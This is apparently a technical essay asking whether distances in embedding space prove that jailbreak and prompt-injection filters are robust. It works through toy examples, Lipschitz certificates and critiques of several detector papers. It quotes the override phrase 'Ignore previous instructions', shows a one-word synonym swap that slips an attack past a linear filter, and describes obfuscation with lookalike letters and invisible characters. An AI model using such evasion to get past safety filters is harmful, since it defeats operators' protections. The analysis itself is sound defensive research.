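# Do embedding-space margins certify the robustness of text classifiers?

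## What is an embedding-space margin, and what would a certificate have to show?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Operators of chatbots and AI agents use classifiers as filters that label each incoming text benign or harmful and block the harmful ones before they reach the language model. Harmful texts include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email.

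Most current classifiers turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and separate the labels in the space of possible embeddings. Researchers can measure distances in this space, and several have treated them as evidence about security. An embedding-space margin is, loosely, such a distance, either between two classes of text or between one text and the place where the label changes. The intuition is that if attacks lie far from harmless texts, an attacker must move an attack's embedding a long way to get it classified as harmless. Whether a margin proves robustness depends on which distance it is and on what the attacker is allowed to do.

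### From a prompt to a label

A tokeniser splits the prompt "Ignore previous instructions", a stock phrase of prompt injection, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In this example, we assume that each word is one token. The network looks up a vector for each token, called a token embedding, in a table, so the embedding for "previous" is the same in every text. An encoder, usually a transformer network, then processes the three vectors together, so that the output at each position depends on its neighbours, and condenses the result into one vector for the whole text, called the sentence embedding.

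*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built this way. Its encoder, which has about 33 million parameters, averages the output vectors of all tokens (mean pooling) and rescales the average to length 1, producing a sentence embedding of 384 numbers. Other systems use the output at a special marker token instead. For example, the text experiment in *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) starts from a 768-number vector of this kind, taken from the encoder BERT.

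The last step is a linear head, which multiplies each coordinate of the sentence embedding by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The logistic-regression version of Reflex-Guard converts the resulting score z to a probability of harm, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and blocks the prompt if that probability reaches a threshold, 0.25 by default. The embeddings at which the label switches form the decision boundary. With a linear head and two labels, this boundary is a flat surface, or a straight line in two dimensions.

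The threshold determines where that surface lies. A threshold of 0.25 puts it at z ≈ −1.1. Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to catch prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside harmless templates. For logistic regression, 0.03 corresponds to z ≈ −3.5. Lowering the threshold this way moves the boundary substantially but does not change the embeddings or the distances between them.

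### Four quantities called a margin

In a toy example, every text has three words, every embedding has two coordinates, and the encoder adds up the token embeddings. "Ignore" and "instructions" each have the token embedding (3, 0) and "previous" has (0, 1), so the attack "Ignore previous instructions" has the embedding (6, 1). The words of the benign prompt "Summarise this email" have the token embeddings (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which add up to (1, 1). Every word in the vocabulary has a first coordinate from 0 to 3. Two more benign texts are at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two more attacks are at (8, 0) and (8, 3).

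The head computes two scores, or logits. The attack score is the first coordinate minus 5.9, and the benign score is 5.9 minus the first coordinate. The classifier picks the label with the higher score, so the boundary is the vertical line at 5.9, which is very close to one of the attacks. The classifier labels all six texts correctly.

| Text | Embedding | Label | Boundary distance | Logit margin | Input margin (words replaced) |
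|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this email" | (1, 1) | benign | 4.9 | 9.8 | 2 |
| Second benign text | (0, 0) | benign | 5.9 | 11.8 | 2 |
| Third benign text | (0, 2) | benign | 5.9 | 11.8 | 2 |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | (6, 1) | attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second attack | (8, 0) | attack | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Third attack | (8, 3) | attack | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1 |

The minimum class distance, Δ, is the smallest distance between the embeddings of any sampled benign text and any sampled attack. Here it is 5, the distance from (1, 1) to (6, 1). Δ is a single number for the whole sample. Adding texts can reduce it but never increase it, and its formula does not include the boundary.

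A single text's boundary distance is how far its embedding must move before the predicted class changes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the closed form for a linear head. It is the difference between two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. With more than two classes, the boundary distance is the smallest result over the rival classes. In the toy example, the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference has length 2. The logits for "Ignore previous instructions" are 0.1 and −0.1, so its boundary distance is 0.2/2 = 0.1, a fiftieth of Δ. Moving the line to 3.5 would raise the smallest boundary distance to 2.5 and leave Δ at 5.

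The 0.2 in that calculation is the logit margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score. With two classes, it is proportional to the boundary distance, but its scale is arbitrary because doubling all the weights and constants doubles every logit margin without moving any boundary.

An attacker cares about the input margin, the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. For images, this is usually measured by the size of the change in pixel values; here it is the number of words replaced. If "disregard" has the token embedding (2.8, 0), replacing "ignore" with it moves the prompt from (6, 1) to (5.8, 1), across the line, and the classifier labels it benign. The input margin is therefore one word. For "Summarise this email", one replacement can raise the first coordinate to at most 4, but two can raise it to 7, so the input margin is two words. The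 attack at (8, 0) is 21 times as far from the boundary as the prompt at (6, 1), but its input margin is also one word, because replacing its highest-scoring word with "previous" takes the first coordinate below 5.4.

### What an attacker may do, and what a certificate proves

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that is similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. "Disregard previous instructions" fits this definition because its label changed even though its meaning stayed the same. Replacing two words to turn "Summarise this email" into "Ignore instructions email" also flips the label, but a filter arguably should stop the resulting text.

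Any claim about robustness needs a perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that an attacker may use. For images, this set is commonly all inputs within some small distance ε of the original. That choice assumes that changes so small do not alter the true class, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Text has no equally obvious counterpart. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) defines the set as a neighbourhood of a sentence and treats choosing a valid neighbourhood as a major difficulty, because the edits have to preserve meaning as the task requires.

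Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to query the system. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack is built after the defence is completely specified and is limited only by the stated threat model. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box.

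A certificate is a proof that the prediction is the same for every member of a stated perturbation set. The certified radius is the size of that set, and it means little without its unit and the space it was measured in. The toy example allows a small certificate. Suppose that replacing a word with a synonym shifts the first coordinate by at most 0.2, and let the perturbation set be all texts that synonym replacement can produce. Three words can then shift the sum by at most 0.6. The attack at (8, 0) stays at 7.4 or above and "Summarise this email" stays at 1.6 or below, so both labels are provably constant under synonym replacement. "Ignore previous instructions" could drop to 5.4, so it gets no certificate. The attack at (8, 0) is certified against synonyms even though its input margin in the table is one arbitrary word, because the two results concern different perturbation sets.

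The proof used two facts, how far an embedding can move and how far away the boundary lies, and did not use Δ. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) splits robustness into the same two parts for speech classifiers. For a real encoder, the first fact is the hard one to establish. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) recounts the usual method, which is to find a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much a function can stretch distances, and divide the margin by L to get a radius.

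*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) computes certificates for a text classifier, a linear recurrent model that processes token embeddings one at a time. The attacker may shift every coordinate of every token embedding by at most δ. Because the model is linear, the scores the attacker can reach form an interval, and an example is certified if the whole interval lies on the correct side of zero. On toxic comments, a training penalty that keeps the recurrence from amplifying shifts raised the share of certified examples from 41% to 59%.

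Thapliyal also found that plain logistic regression on averaged token embeddings separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly on three benchmarks, and presents certification as something such a probe lacks. That seems too strong, because a linear probe is easy to certify against shifts of token embeddings. If each coordinate of each token embedding moves by at most δ, so does each coordinate of the average, and the probe's score changes by at most δ times the sum of its absolute weights. Relating δ to specific text edits is harder, and Thapliyal acknowledges that this takes a separate calibration.

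A certificate also doesn't apply outside the set it was proved for. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a bound on a model's vulnerability from its stability in a small ball around each input, but excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks because those attacks leave the ball. Carlini and colleagues raise a related limit, which is that proofs of this type generally cover a specific list of examples and not new inputs.

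### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If someone has flipped the label of "Summarise this email" with three replacements, its input margin is at most three. Showing that one replacement can lift the first coordinate to 4 at most proves that the margin exceeds one. Once somebody finds a flip with two replacements, the margin is known to be exactly two.

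A failed attack gives neither. An attacker who tries a thousand substitutes for "previous" in the attack prompt will fail every time, because no word has a negative first coordinate and the sum never drops below 6. The input margin is still one word, because replacing a different word would change the classification. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Skilled attackers do better than random testing but can still miss failures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial inputs that exist.

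In practice the two bounds are rarely equal. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, note that verifying robustness is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, a common type, so no known method does it efficiently in general. On small networks, their certified lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact answer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two bounds on ten images of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bounds from a gradient-based attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds.

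Some of that gap probably comes more from loose proofs than from weak attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) had to use formal verification to find the true minimum distortion and show that one strong attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of it.

### The question in its two directions

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming that a large distance from the decision boundary shows robustness. Their prompt-injection detector scores a language model's internal vectors, and they call a benign input's distance from the boundary its "latent robustness radius". They prove that shifting the internal vector by less than this radius cannot get the input flagged. This is a certificate for internal vectors. However, the attacker they describe can only insert text, and wants malicious text to pass as benign, while the radius only covers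 benign text being flagged as malicious.

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, argue that a small distance shows fragility. They disguised prompts with lookalike letters, invisible characters and similar tricks, and trained detectors that reached about 99% accuracy. For one detector, the minimum distance between clean and disguised prompts was 1.02, which they interpret as a structural weakness that the accuracy figure hides.

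If the classifier correctly labels both texts in the closest pair with opposite labels, the straight segment between their embeddings crosses the boundary, so at least one embedding lies within Δ/2 of it. Δ/2 is therefore an upper bound on the smallest boundary distance in the sample, but Δ gives no lower bound. In the toy example, Δ/2 is 2.5 and the smallest boundary distance is 0.1, but that distance could have been 0.001 with the same Δ. A small Δ does mean that some embedding lies near the boundary, but whether an attacker can write a text whose embedding lands on the other side depends on the encoder and the edits allowed.

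## What do the distances reported for text classifiers measure?

Mashaido and Das give enough figures to test whether their minimum class distance of 1.02 really shows that the detector is fragile.

### The texts behind the 1.02

Mashaido and Das generated 10,000 texts for each of four classes. Clean texts are sentences made by filling templates with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Prefix texts have all or part of an instruction before such a sentence, and suffix texts have it after. They made obfuscated texts by altering sentences with a random mix of lookalike letters (such as Cyrillic for Latin), invisible characters, emoji or stray punctuation, and fragments of instructions.

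They then fine-tuned three encoders from the BERT family to tell the four classes apart. DistilBERT and BERT-Medium reached 99.3% accuracy and BERT-Base 99.4%.

Their formula for the margin is the minimum class distance, restricted to clean and obfuscated texts:

Δ = min ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖, over all clean texts x and obfuscated texts y,

where φ(x) is the final-layer embedding of x and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. For DistilBERT they also report the mean and standard deviation of the distances within and between classes.

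| | Clean | Suffix | Prefix | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.71 ± 0.84 | 25.65 ± 0.23 | 25.79 ± 0.17 | 24.34 ± 4.51 |
| Suffix | | 1.21 ± 0.40 | 23.93 ± 0.18 | 25.05 ± 0.18 |
| Prefix | | | 1.51 ± 0.60 | 25.15 ± 0.19 |
| Obfuscated | | | | 3.33 ± 6.23 |

Most of this table shows four tight clusters, each about 25 from the others, probably because Mashaido and Das fine-tuned the encoder on exactly these labels. The two entries with large spreads both involve obfuscated texts. Mashaido and Das conclude from these spreads and the Δ of 1.02 that obfuscated prompts partly "collapse" onto the region of clean prompts.

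They didn't attack the detector, adaptively or otherwise, to test whether the fragility was real. They also report distances only for DistilBERT. For the other two encoders, they show two-dimensional plots and conclude from them that a larger model does not increase the margin, without reporting the margins themselves.

### What a minimum over 100 million pairs shows

Δ is the distance between the closest pair of clean and obfuscated texts. With 10,000 texts in each class, that is one pair out of 100 million. Adding texts can lower Δ but never raise it, so its value depends on how many texts the researchers sampled.

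Suppose one obfuscated text in 1,000 is about 1 away from the nearest clean text, and the rest are about 25 away. A researcher who samples 100 obfuscated texts has a 10% chance of including one of the close ones, so they will usually report a Δ near 25. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 texts, and with 10,000 it is almost certain that Δ will be near 1. The classifier hasn't changed, but a reader who judges it by Δ would usually call it robust after 100 samples and fragile after 10,000.

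Mashaido and Das don't state how many texts went into their distance table, so a reader cannot tell how thoroughly they searched for the closest pair. The minimum distance can also be the same whether one text is unusually close or several hundred are. The share of obfuscated texts that have a clean text within some fixed distance would be more informative, because a larger sample makes that share more precise but tends to lower the minimum. No statistic of this kind covers attack types missing from the sample.

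Whether a distance of 1.02 is small depends on the scale of the embedding. In Reflex-Guard, Ahmed and colleagues' filter, all embeddings have length 1, so the maximum distance between two is 2, and 1.02 would be over half of that. In the DistilBERT embeddings, 1.02 is less than the average distance between two clean texts.

### Two clusters instead of a collapse

The distances between pairs of obfuscated texts have a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 6.23. Distances cannot be negative, so a spread that large requires many short distances and a few very long ones. Mashaido and Das interpret the spread as "severe latent-space instability", but the same figures would result if nearly all obfuscated texts formed one tight cluster and a few sat among the clean texts.

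The following calculation is not in their paper. Let p be the share of obfuscated texts that sit in the clean cluster, and assume that these stray texts are as far from clean texts as clean texts are from each other, 1.71 on average. Let D be the distance from the clean cluster to all other obfuscated texts. Ignoring variation within clusters, the clean-to-obfuscated distances have

mean = 1.71p + D(1 − p)

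standard deviation = (D − 1.71) × √(p(1 − p)).

Setting these equal to the reported 24.34 and 4.51 gives p ≈ 3.8% and D ≈ 25.2. Two equations in two unknowns were likely to have some solution, but this one is plausible because 25.2 falls within the range of distances between the other clusters, 23.9 to 25.8.

The distances among obfuscated texts provide a better test. A pair is split between the two clusters if exactly one member is a stray, which happens for 2p(1 − p), or 7.3%, of pairs. The texts in a split pair are about 25.2 apart. For the overall mean to be 3.33, the remaining pairs must average 1.6, which fits the 1.2 to 1.7 found within the other classes. The standard deviation should then be √(0.073 × 0.927) × (25.2 − 1.6), or about 6.1. Mashaido and Das report a standard deviation of 6.23, which the calculation did not use.

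The other columns of the table also suggest two separate clusters rather than a continuous spread between them. An obfuscated text halfway along the straight line from its own cluster to the clean one would be only about 22 from the suffix texts. The obfuscated-to-suffix distances are 25.05 ± 0.18, so fewer than one text in 200 could be at that halfway point. Texts could still lie between the clusters on a curved path that stays 25 from the suffix texts, but the figures give no evidence of this.

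### Are the stray texts just errors?

DistilBERT misclassifies 0.7% of texts. If the four classes are equally common in the test set and every error is an obfuscated text labeled clean, it mislabels four times that share, or 2.8%, of obfuscated texts. By the calculation above, 3.8% of obfuscated texts fall in the clean cluster, so up to about three-quarters of these "collapsed" texts could be ordinary misclassifications.

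The distance table supports assigning every error to the obfuscated class, the only one with a visible number of members in the wrong cluster. If even 1% of suffix texts sat in the clean cluster, the standard deviation of the clean-to-suffix distances would be about 2.4, but the reported value is 0.23. If 1% of clean texts sat among the obfuscated ones, the standard deviation of the clean-to-clean distances would exceed 3, but it is 0.84.

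This still assumes that a text in the clean cluster usually gets the clean label, and that the distances and the accuracy come from similar samples. The remaining percentage point could be obfuscated texts that the detector labels correctly despite their position, the case Mashaido and Das have in mind. It could also come from sampling noise or from differences between the texts used for the two measurements.

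A small Δ means an embedding is near the boundary only if the detector gives the closest pair different labels. If it labels both texts clean, the pair shows only that the detector missed an obfuscated text, which the accuracy figure already counts. Mashaido and Das describe the overlap as happening "despite correct predictions", but they support this with overall accuracy and do not report the detector's labels for the closest pairs. Checking those labels would take a few lines of code and largely settle whether the small Δ reflects closeness to the boundary.

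If the calculation is right, the detector would catch about 97% of obfuscated texts, noticeably fewer than the overall accuracy of 99.3% implies, because the three easier classes raise the average. That would be a real weakness, though a more familiar one than collapse. Reporting accuracy for each class would have shown it without any geometry.

The strays may result from how Mashaido and Das made the texts. They apply three kinds of change at random: lookalike letters, invisible characters or other noise, and instruction fragments. Some obfuscated texts may therefore have been altered very little. If each change were skipped independently one time in three, 3.7% of the texts would be unaltered clean sentences labelled "obfuscated". Mashaido and Das do not give the actual probabilities, so the match with 3.8% is not evidence that this happened, but it shows that a random procedure could easily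 produce the pattern. A text with no instruction is not an attack, so placing it among the clean texts would arguably be correct. Mashaido and Das did not test whether the obfuscated texts still worked as injections against a language model.

The closest clean–obfuscated pair is 1.02 apart, which is large for a minimum, although Mashaido and Das read it as small. If the stray texts were thoroughly mixed in with the clean ones, that pair should be much closer than a typical pair of clean texts. But 1.02 is less than one standard deviation below the clean-to-clean mean, so many pairs of clean texts are probably closer than that. Either the strays sit at the edge of the clean cluster or Mashaido and Das measured distances on a small sample.

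### Distances between class averages

Ahmed and colleagues use a different measure, the distance between the mean embeddings of harmful and benign prompts. They state that this distance must exceed some minimum for classification to be effective. They don't give a value for either, but treat the good performance of their classifiers as confirmation that the condition holds.

A distance between means is much more stable than a minimum, since one unusual text in a large sample barely changes it. But it can fail to reflect the texts an attacker would care about. In the toy example of the previous section, the class means are 7.0 apart and Δ is 5, yet one attack is only 0.1 from the boundary. In the two-cluster reading of the DistilBERT distances, the strays move the mean of the obfuscated class 3.8% of the way towards the clean mean. The distance between the means would drop from roughly 25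 to 24, and Δ from roughly 25 to 1.

A classifier can also perform well when the class means are close together. If the texts of each class vary little in one direction, a linear classifier can separate two classes whose means nearly coincide. If one class surrounds the other, a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly even when their means are identical. Reflex-Guard's performance is therefore evidence that its classifiers can distinguish the test prompts, but only weak evidence about the distance in the formula.

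The logistic-regression version had a high AUC, 0.984. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the two classes are "already well separated in the embedding space".

It is harder to say how much space lies between the classes, because the reported scores conflict. The best version of Reflex-Guard, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, has 95.2% precision and 95.9% recall at the default threshold of 0.25. With 2,568 harmful and 2,000 benign test prompts, that implies about 124 benign prompts scored above 0.25. Elsewhere, Ahmed and colleagues report that none of the 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.027. These results contradict each other if they are for the same model and prompts, as the descriptions suggest.

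The scores for DrAttack's template-based prompts have a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues report that most of the 60 DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which would put them below the highest-scoring benign prompt. But they also report a mean of 0.05 and perfect detection at a threshold of 0.03, which both require higher scores. The conclusion that DrAttack prompts are "still separated from benign prompts" depends on which of these figures is correct.

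Earlier work with similar methods found much less separation. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, embedded 467,057 prompts with three general-purpose encoders and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using three projection methods. None of the plots showed a clear gap between benign and malicious prompts. Logistic regression on the embeddings reached AUCs of 0.608 to 0.637, and random forests, which can fit curved and broken boundaries, reached 0.730 to 0.764.

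The plots are weak evidence of overlap. The two plotted dimensions capture about a quarter of the variation in the one projection method for which Ayub and Majumdar report this figure, so classes that overlap in a plot could be separate in the other 382 to 1,534 dimensions. The classifiers are better evidence because they used every dimension. However, their AUCs are only loosely comparable with Reflex-Guard's, because Ayub and Majumdar appear to have computed them from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores, which usually gives lower values.

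### How the choice of texts changes the separation

Even allowing for that, 0.61 and 0.98 are far apart, given that both come from logistic regression on embeddings from small general-purpose encoders. The encoders differ, but differences in the data probably explain much of the gap.

Ahmed and colleagues took all their benign training prompts from one collection, AlpacaEval, and all their harmful ones from another, Anthropic's red-teaming data. A classifier could therefore do well in training by learning which collection a prompt came from. The harmful test prompts come from three other sources, so they do test generalisation to new harmful prompts, but the benign test prompts are again from AlpacaEval. Of the 2,568 harmful test prompts, 800 derive from a set of Bengali queries, and none of the benign ones do. Any feature that picks out AlpacaEval's style of English would help to separate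 the two classes, even if it had nothing to do with harm.

Ayub and Majumdar's data left less room for this. Before they removed duplicates, about 97% of their prompts came from a single dataset. The other five datasets together hold only 18,080 prompts, and each class has over 100,000, so most prompts in each class must come from that single dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of dataset identity directly by training linear classifiers on the internal vectors of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 collections of attacks and benign texts. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when he held out one entire collection at a time and tested on it. A separate classifier identified a text's collection 89% of the time from the internal vectors, and 96.6% of the time from a sparser set of features computed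 from them.

After Fomin merged two near-identical collections, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only attacks or only benign texts, so identifying the collection was often enough to predict the label. This was only part of the problem, because accuracy on five collections that contained both classes also fell by 12.5 percentage points when he held them out.

The obvious remedy is to match the two classes on everything except the attack. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) does this by dividing the training data into cells by attack type and language, then pairing the attacks in each cell with benign texts of similar format, topic and length. Corll then trains a linear classifier on short sequences of characters. In an early version of the project, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.837 with fully matched training data, 0.819 when half the data was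 unmatched, and 0.788 when all of it was. Classifiers trained on loosely organised data tended to rely on fragments of words like "secret" and "password", which indicate a sensitive topic more than an attack.

A drop of five points is modest. Corll's classifier uses no embeddings, so the result concerns separation by features in general, not embedding distances in particular. Corll began from Ayub and Majumdar's finding and asked whether prompt injection is inherently hard for linear classifiers or only hard in the embeddings those two used. The final version of Mirror reached an F1 of 0.921 on 524 held-out texts, so a linear boundary can work well on curated data. Because Corll changed both the representation and the data, the result doesn't show why Ayub and Majumdar did not find such a boundary.

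Corll also found a cruder source of false separation in the unmatched comparison data, where 18.6% of the texts overlapped between training and evaluation. This overlap made the unmatched classifier look better than it was until Corll removed those texts. Even the cleaned-up Mirror classifier's performance depended heavily on which benign texts it was tested on. It raised false alarms on 51.9% of 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks.

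Benign texts can change the result even more. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of an intermediate layer's next-token predictions at each position in a prompt, then calculated how consistently that uncertainty rises or falls across the prompt. This score is not a distance between embeddings, but researchers also use it to show that jailbreaks and benign prompts look different inside a language model.

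With ordinary benign prompts, the average AUC was 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced these with benign prompts, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," whose wording is close to that of harmful requests. With the same models and harmful prompts, the averages fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma.

They attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups. But overlap alone would lower the AUC only to 0.5, and these values are lower still, so the benign prompts tended to look more like jailbreaks than the harmful ones did. For Llama and one of the harmful sets, the AUC was 0.09, meaning that a benign prompt scored as more suspicious than a harmful one 91% of the time. The signal presumably tracks some feature of wording or length that happened to go with harm in the first comparison and with harmlessness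 in the second. Nikolenko and colleagues accept a version of this, calling the signal "a comparative score relative to a chosen reference benign set".

Results also depend on the choice of attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) put 2,000 injections and 1,000 benign texts into the same template and tested five detectors that read a model's internal state. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.683 to 0.935. Gupta and Tembey also split the attacks by whether the model had followed the injected instruction. Of the five detectors, PIShield is the closest to the classifiers discussed above because it fits a linear classifier to the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. On Qwen, its AUC for separating attacks from benign texts was 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones.

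## When does a distance between embeddings guarantee anything about inputs?

Matching the texts more carefully would make these distances more informative, but they would still be distances between embeddings, whereas an attacker changes the text. A guarantee about the text also requires the encoder's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far a given change in the input can move the embedding.

### Dividing by L

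Let φ(x) be the embedding of an input x, and make two assumptions. The head gives the same label to every embedding within a distance r of φ(x). The encoder never stretches distances from x by more than a factor of L, so that

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L × d(x, y)

for every other input y, where d is whatever distance we use for inputs. The prediction is then the same for every input within r/L of x.

The proof takes an input y within r/L of x. The inequality puts y's embedding within L × (r/L) = r of φ(x), and the head gives every embedding within that distance the same label. This holds however the attacker found y. Since the proof applies the inequality only to inputs within r/L of x, L only needs to be valid for those inputs.

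*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves the result in this general form and calls it "somewhat trivial". *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) had already given a practical version, showing how to compute certified radii for fairly large image classifiers by dividing a margin by L.

The toy encoder from the first section adds up three token embeddings of two numbers each. If we treat its input as one list of six numbers, the sum moves furthest when all three tokens shift in the same direction, which gives L = √3 ≈ 1.73. The attack at (8, 0) is 2.1 from the boundary, so its certified radius is 2.1/1.73 = 1.21. "Ignore previous instructions" is 0.1 from the boundary, so its radius is only 0.058. Replacing "ignore" with "disregard" moves the input by 0.2, which is outside that radius, and flips the label.

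The distance d can also be a number of edits. In the toy example, replacing one word shifts the first coordinate by at most 3. "Summarise this email" is 4.9 from the boundary, so one replacement cannot change its label (4.9/3 ≈ 1.6, rounded down to one). This is consistent with its input margin of two.

### Finding r for different heads

For a linear head, r is the boundary distance from the first section:

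r = (difference in logits) / ‖w − w′‖,

where w and w′ are the weight vectors of the predicted class and its closest rival. The formula divides by ‖w − w′‖ because that is the most by which one unit of movement can close the gap between the two logits.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give one certificate that divides this r by the encoder's L. Their cruder one needs only the logit margin and a Lipschitz constant for the whole classifier, from the input to the logits. Its radius is the logit margin divided by √2 times that constant, with the √2 included because an attacker can lower the predicted class's logit and raise a rival's at the same time. For the toy attack at (8, 0), the logit margin is 4.2 and the Lipschitz constant is √6, which again gives 1.21. The two certificates often differ, and in their experiments they used the one with the weight vectors.

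A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more example embeddings for each class, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. Let d⁺ be the distance from φ(x) to the closest prototype of the predicted class, and d⁻ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. Moving the embedding by s can lengthen d⁺ by at most s and shorten d⁻ by at most s, so the label cannot change while 2s is less than d⁻ − d⁺. This gives

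r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

If we use the two class means in the toy example as prototypes, "Ignore previous instructions" gets a radius of 2.1 in embedding space, compared with 0.1 under the linear head. The embeddings and the minimum class distance Δ are the same in both cases.

Δ does give a radius for one kind of head, a nearest-neighbour rule that stores every sampled text as a prototype. Each sampled text is its own closest prototype, so d⁺ is 0 and d⁻ is at least Δ. Every sampled text therefore has a radius of at least Δ/2 in embedding space.

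This guarantee extends to new texts only if their embeddings are close to those of sampled texts. By the triangle inequality, a new text at a distance s from a sampled text of its own class has a radius of at least Δ/2 − s, which guarantees nothing once s reaches Δ/2. With Mashaido and Das's Δ of 1.02, that limit is 0.51, while the average distance between two of their clean texts is 1.71. Most new texts might still be within 0.51 of a sampled text if the sample is dense enough, but that would need to be checked.

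The detectors in the previous section use trained heads. Δ alone gives no radius for a trained head, because the boundary can lie arbitrarily close to a sampled text however large Δ is. Δ is still not enough when training finds the best possible line. For example, suppose two benign texts embed at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and two attacks at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Δ is 1, but no straight line separates the classes, so every linear head misclassifies at least one of the four texts.

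### Multiplying every distance by ten

Even a correct r means little without L, because the scale of an embedding is arbitrary. Suppose we multiply every coordinate of the toy embeddings by ten and divide the head's weights by ten, leaving its constants unchanged. Each logit is a sum of weights times coordinates plus a constant, so the two changes cancel and the classifier behaves as before.

| | Original | Embedding × 10, weights ÷ 10 |
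|---|---|---|
| Minimum class distance Δ | 5 | 50 |
| Boundary distance of "Ignore previous instructions" | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lipschitz constant L of the encoder | 1.73 | 17.3 |
| Logit margin of "Ignore previous instructions" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Certified radius of "Ignore previous instructions" | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Anyone who judged the classifier by Δ would conclude that it had become ten times as robust. Comparisons between encoders have the same problem, since one encoder may produce longer vectors.

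Fixing the length of the embeddings, as Reflex-Guard does, removes this freedom but does not limit L. An encoder can map every attack to one point on the unit sphere and every benign text to the opposite point, with Δ at its maximum of 2, and its output can still jump between them after a tiny change in the input. Rescaling can also increase L, because dividing a vector by its length can multiply small changes by one over that length, which amplifies them when the averaged vector is shorter than 1.

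A large distance between embeddings can even be evidence of a large L. Take two inputs that are d apart and get different labels, and let D be the distance between their embeddings. As with the closest pair in the first section, at least one of the embeddings is within D/2 of the boundary. Any L that holds for this pair is at least D/d, so that input's certified radius is at most (D/2)/(D/d) = d/2, half the distance between the inputs. This limit doesn't depend on D, so moving the embeddings further apart doesn't raise it.

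Mashaido and Das's obfuscated texts typically lie at an embedding distance of about 25 from clean text. The detector needs some separation to tell the classes apart, but this distance also suggests that small changes to a text, such as lookalike letters, can move its embedding a long way.

### How much a bound on L gives away

Khan and colleagues note that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. In practice, researchers compute an upper bound, usually by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. Using an upper bound keeps the certificate valid but makes the radius smaller than the exact L would.

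Tsuzuku and colleagues compared certified radii with the sizes of the attacks they found on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, roughly the size of a one-step change to nine pixels on the usual 0–255 scale. The median attack was about 80 times as large, at 0.97. They estimated that a factor of 40 in this gap came from the computed bound exceeding the network's actual Lipschitz constant, which they had to estimate from gradients.

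They then trained the network to have larger certified radii by adding √2 × c × L to the logit of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. The network could then achieve a low loss only if the correct class's logit exceeded the others by that much. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the typical attack that broke the ordinary network. The attacks they found on this network were now only 1.72 times as large as the certified radii.

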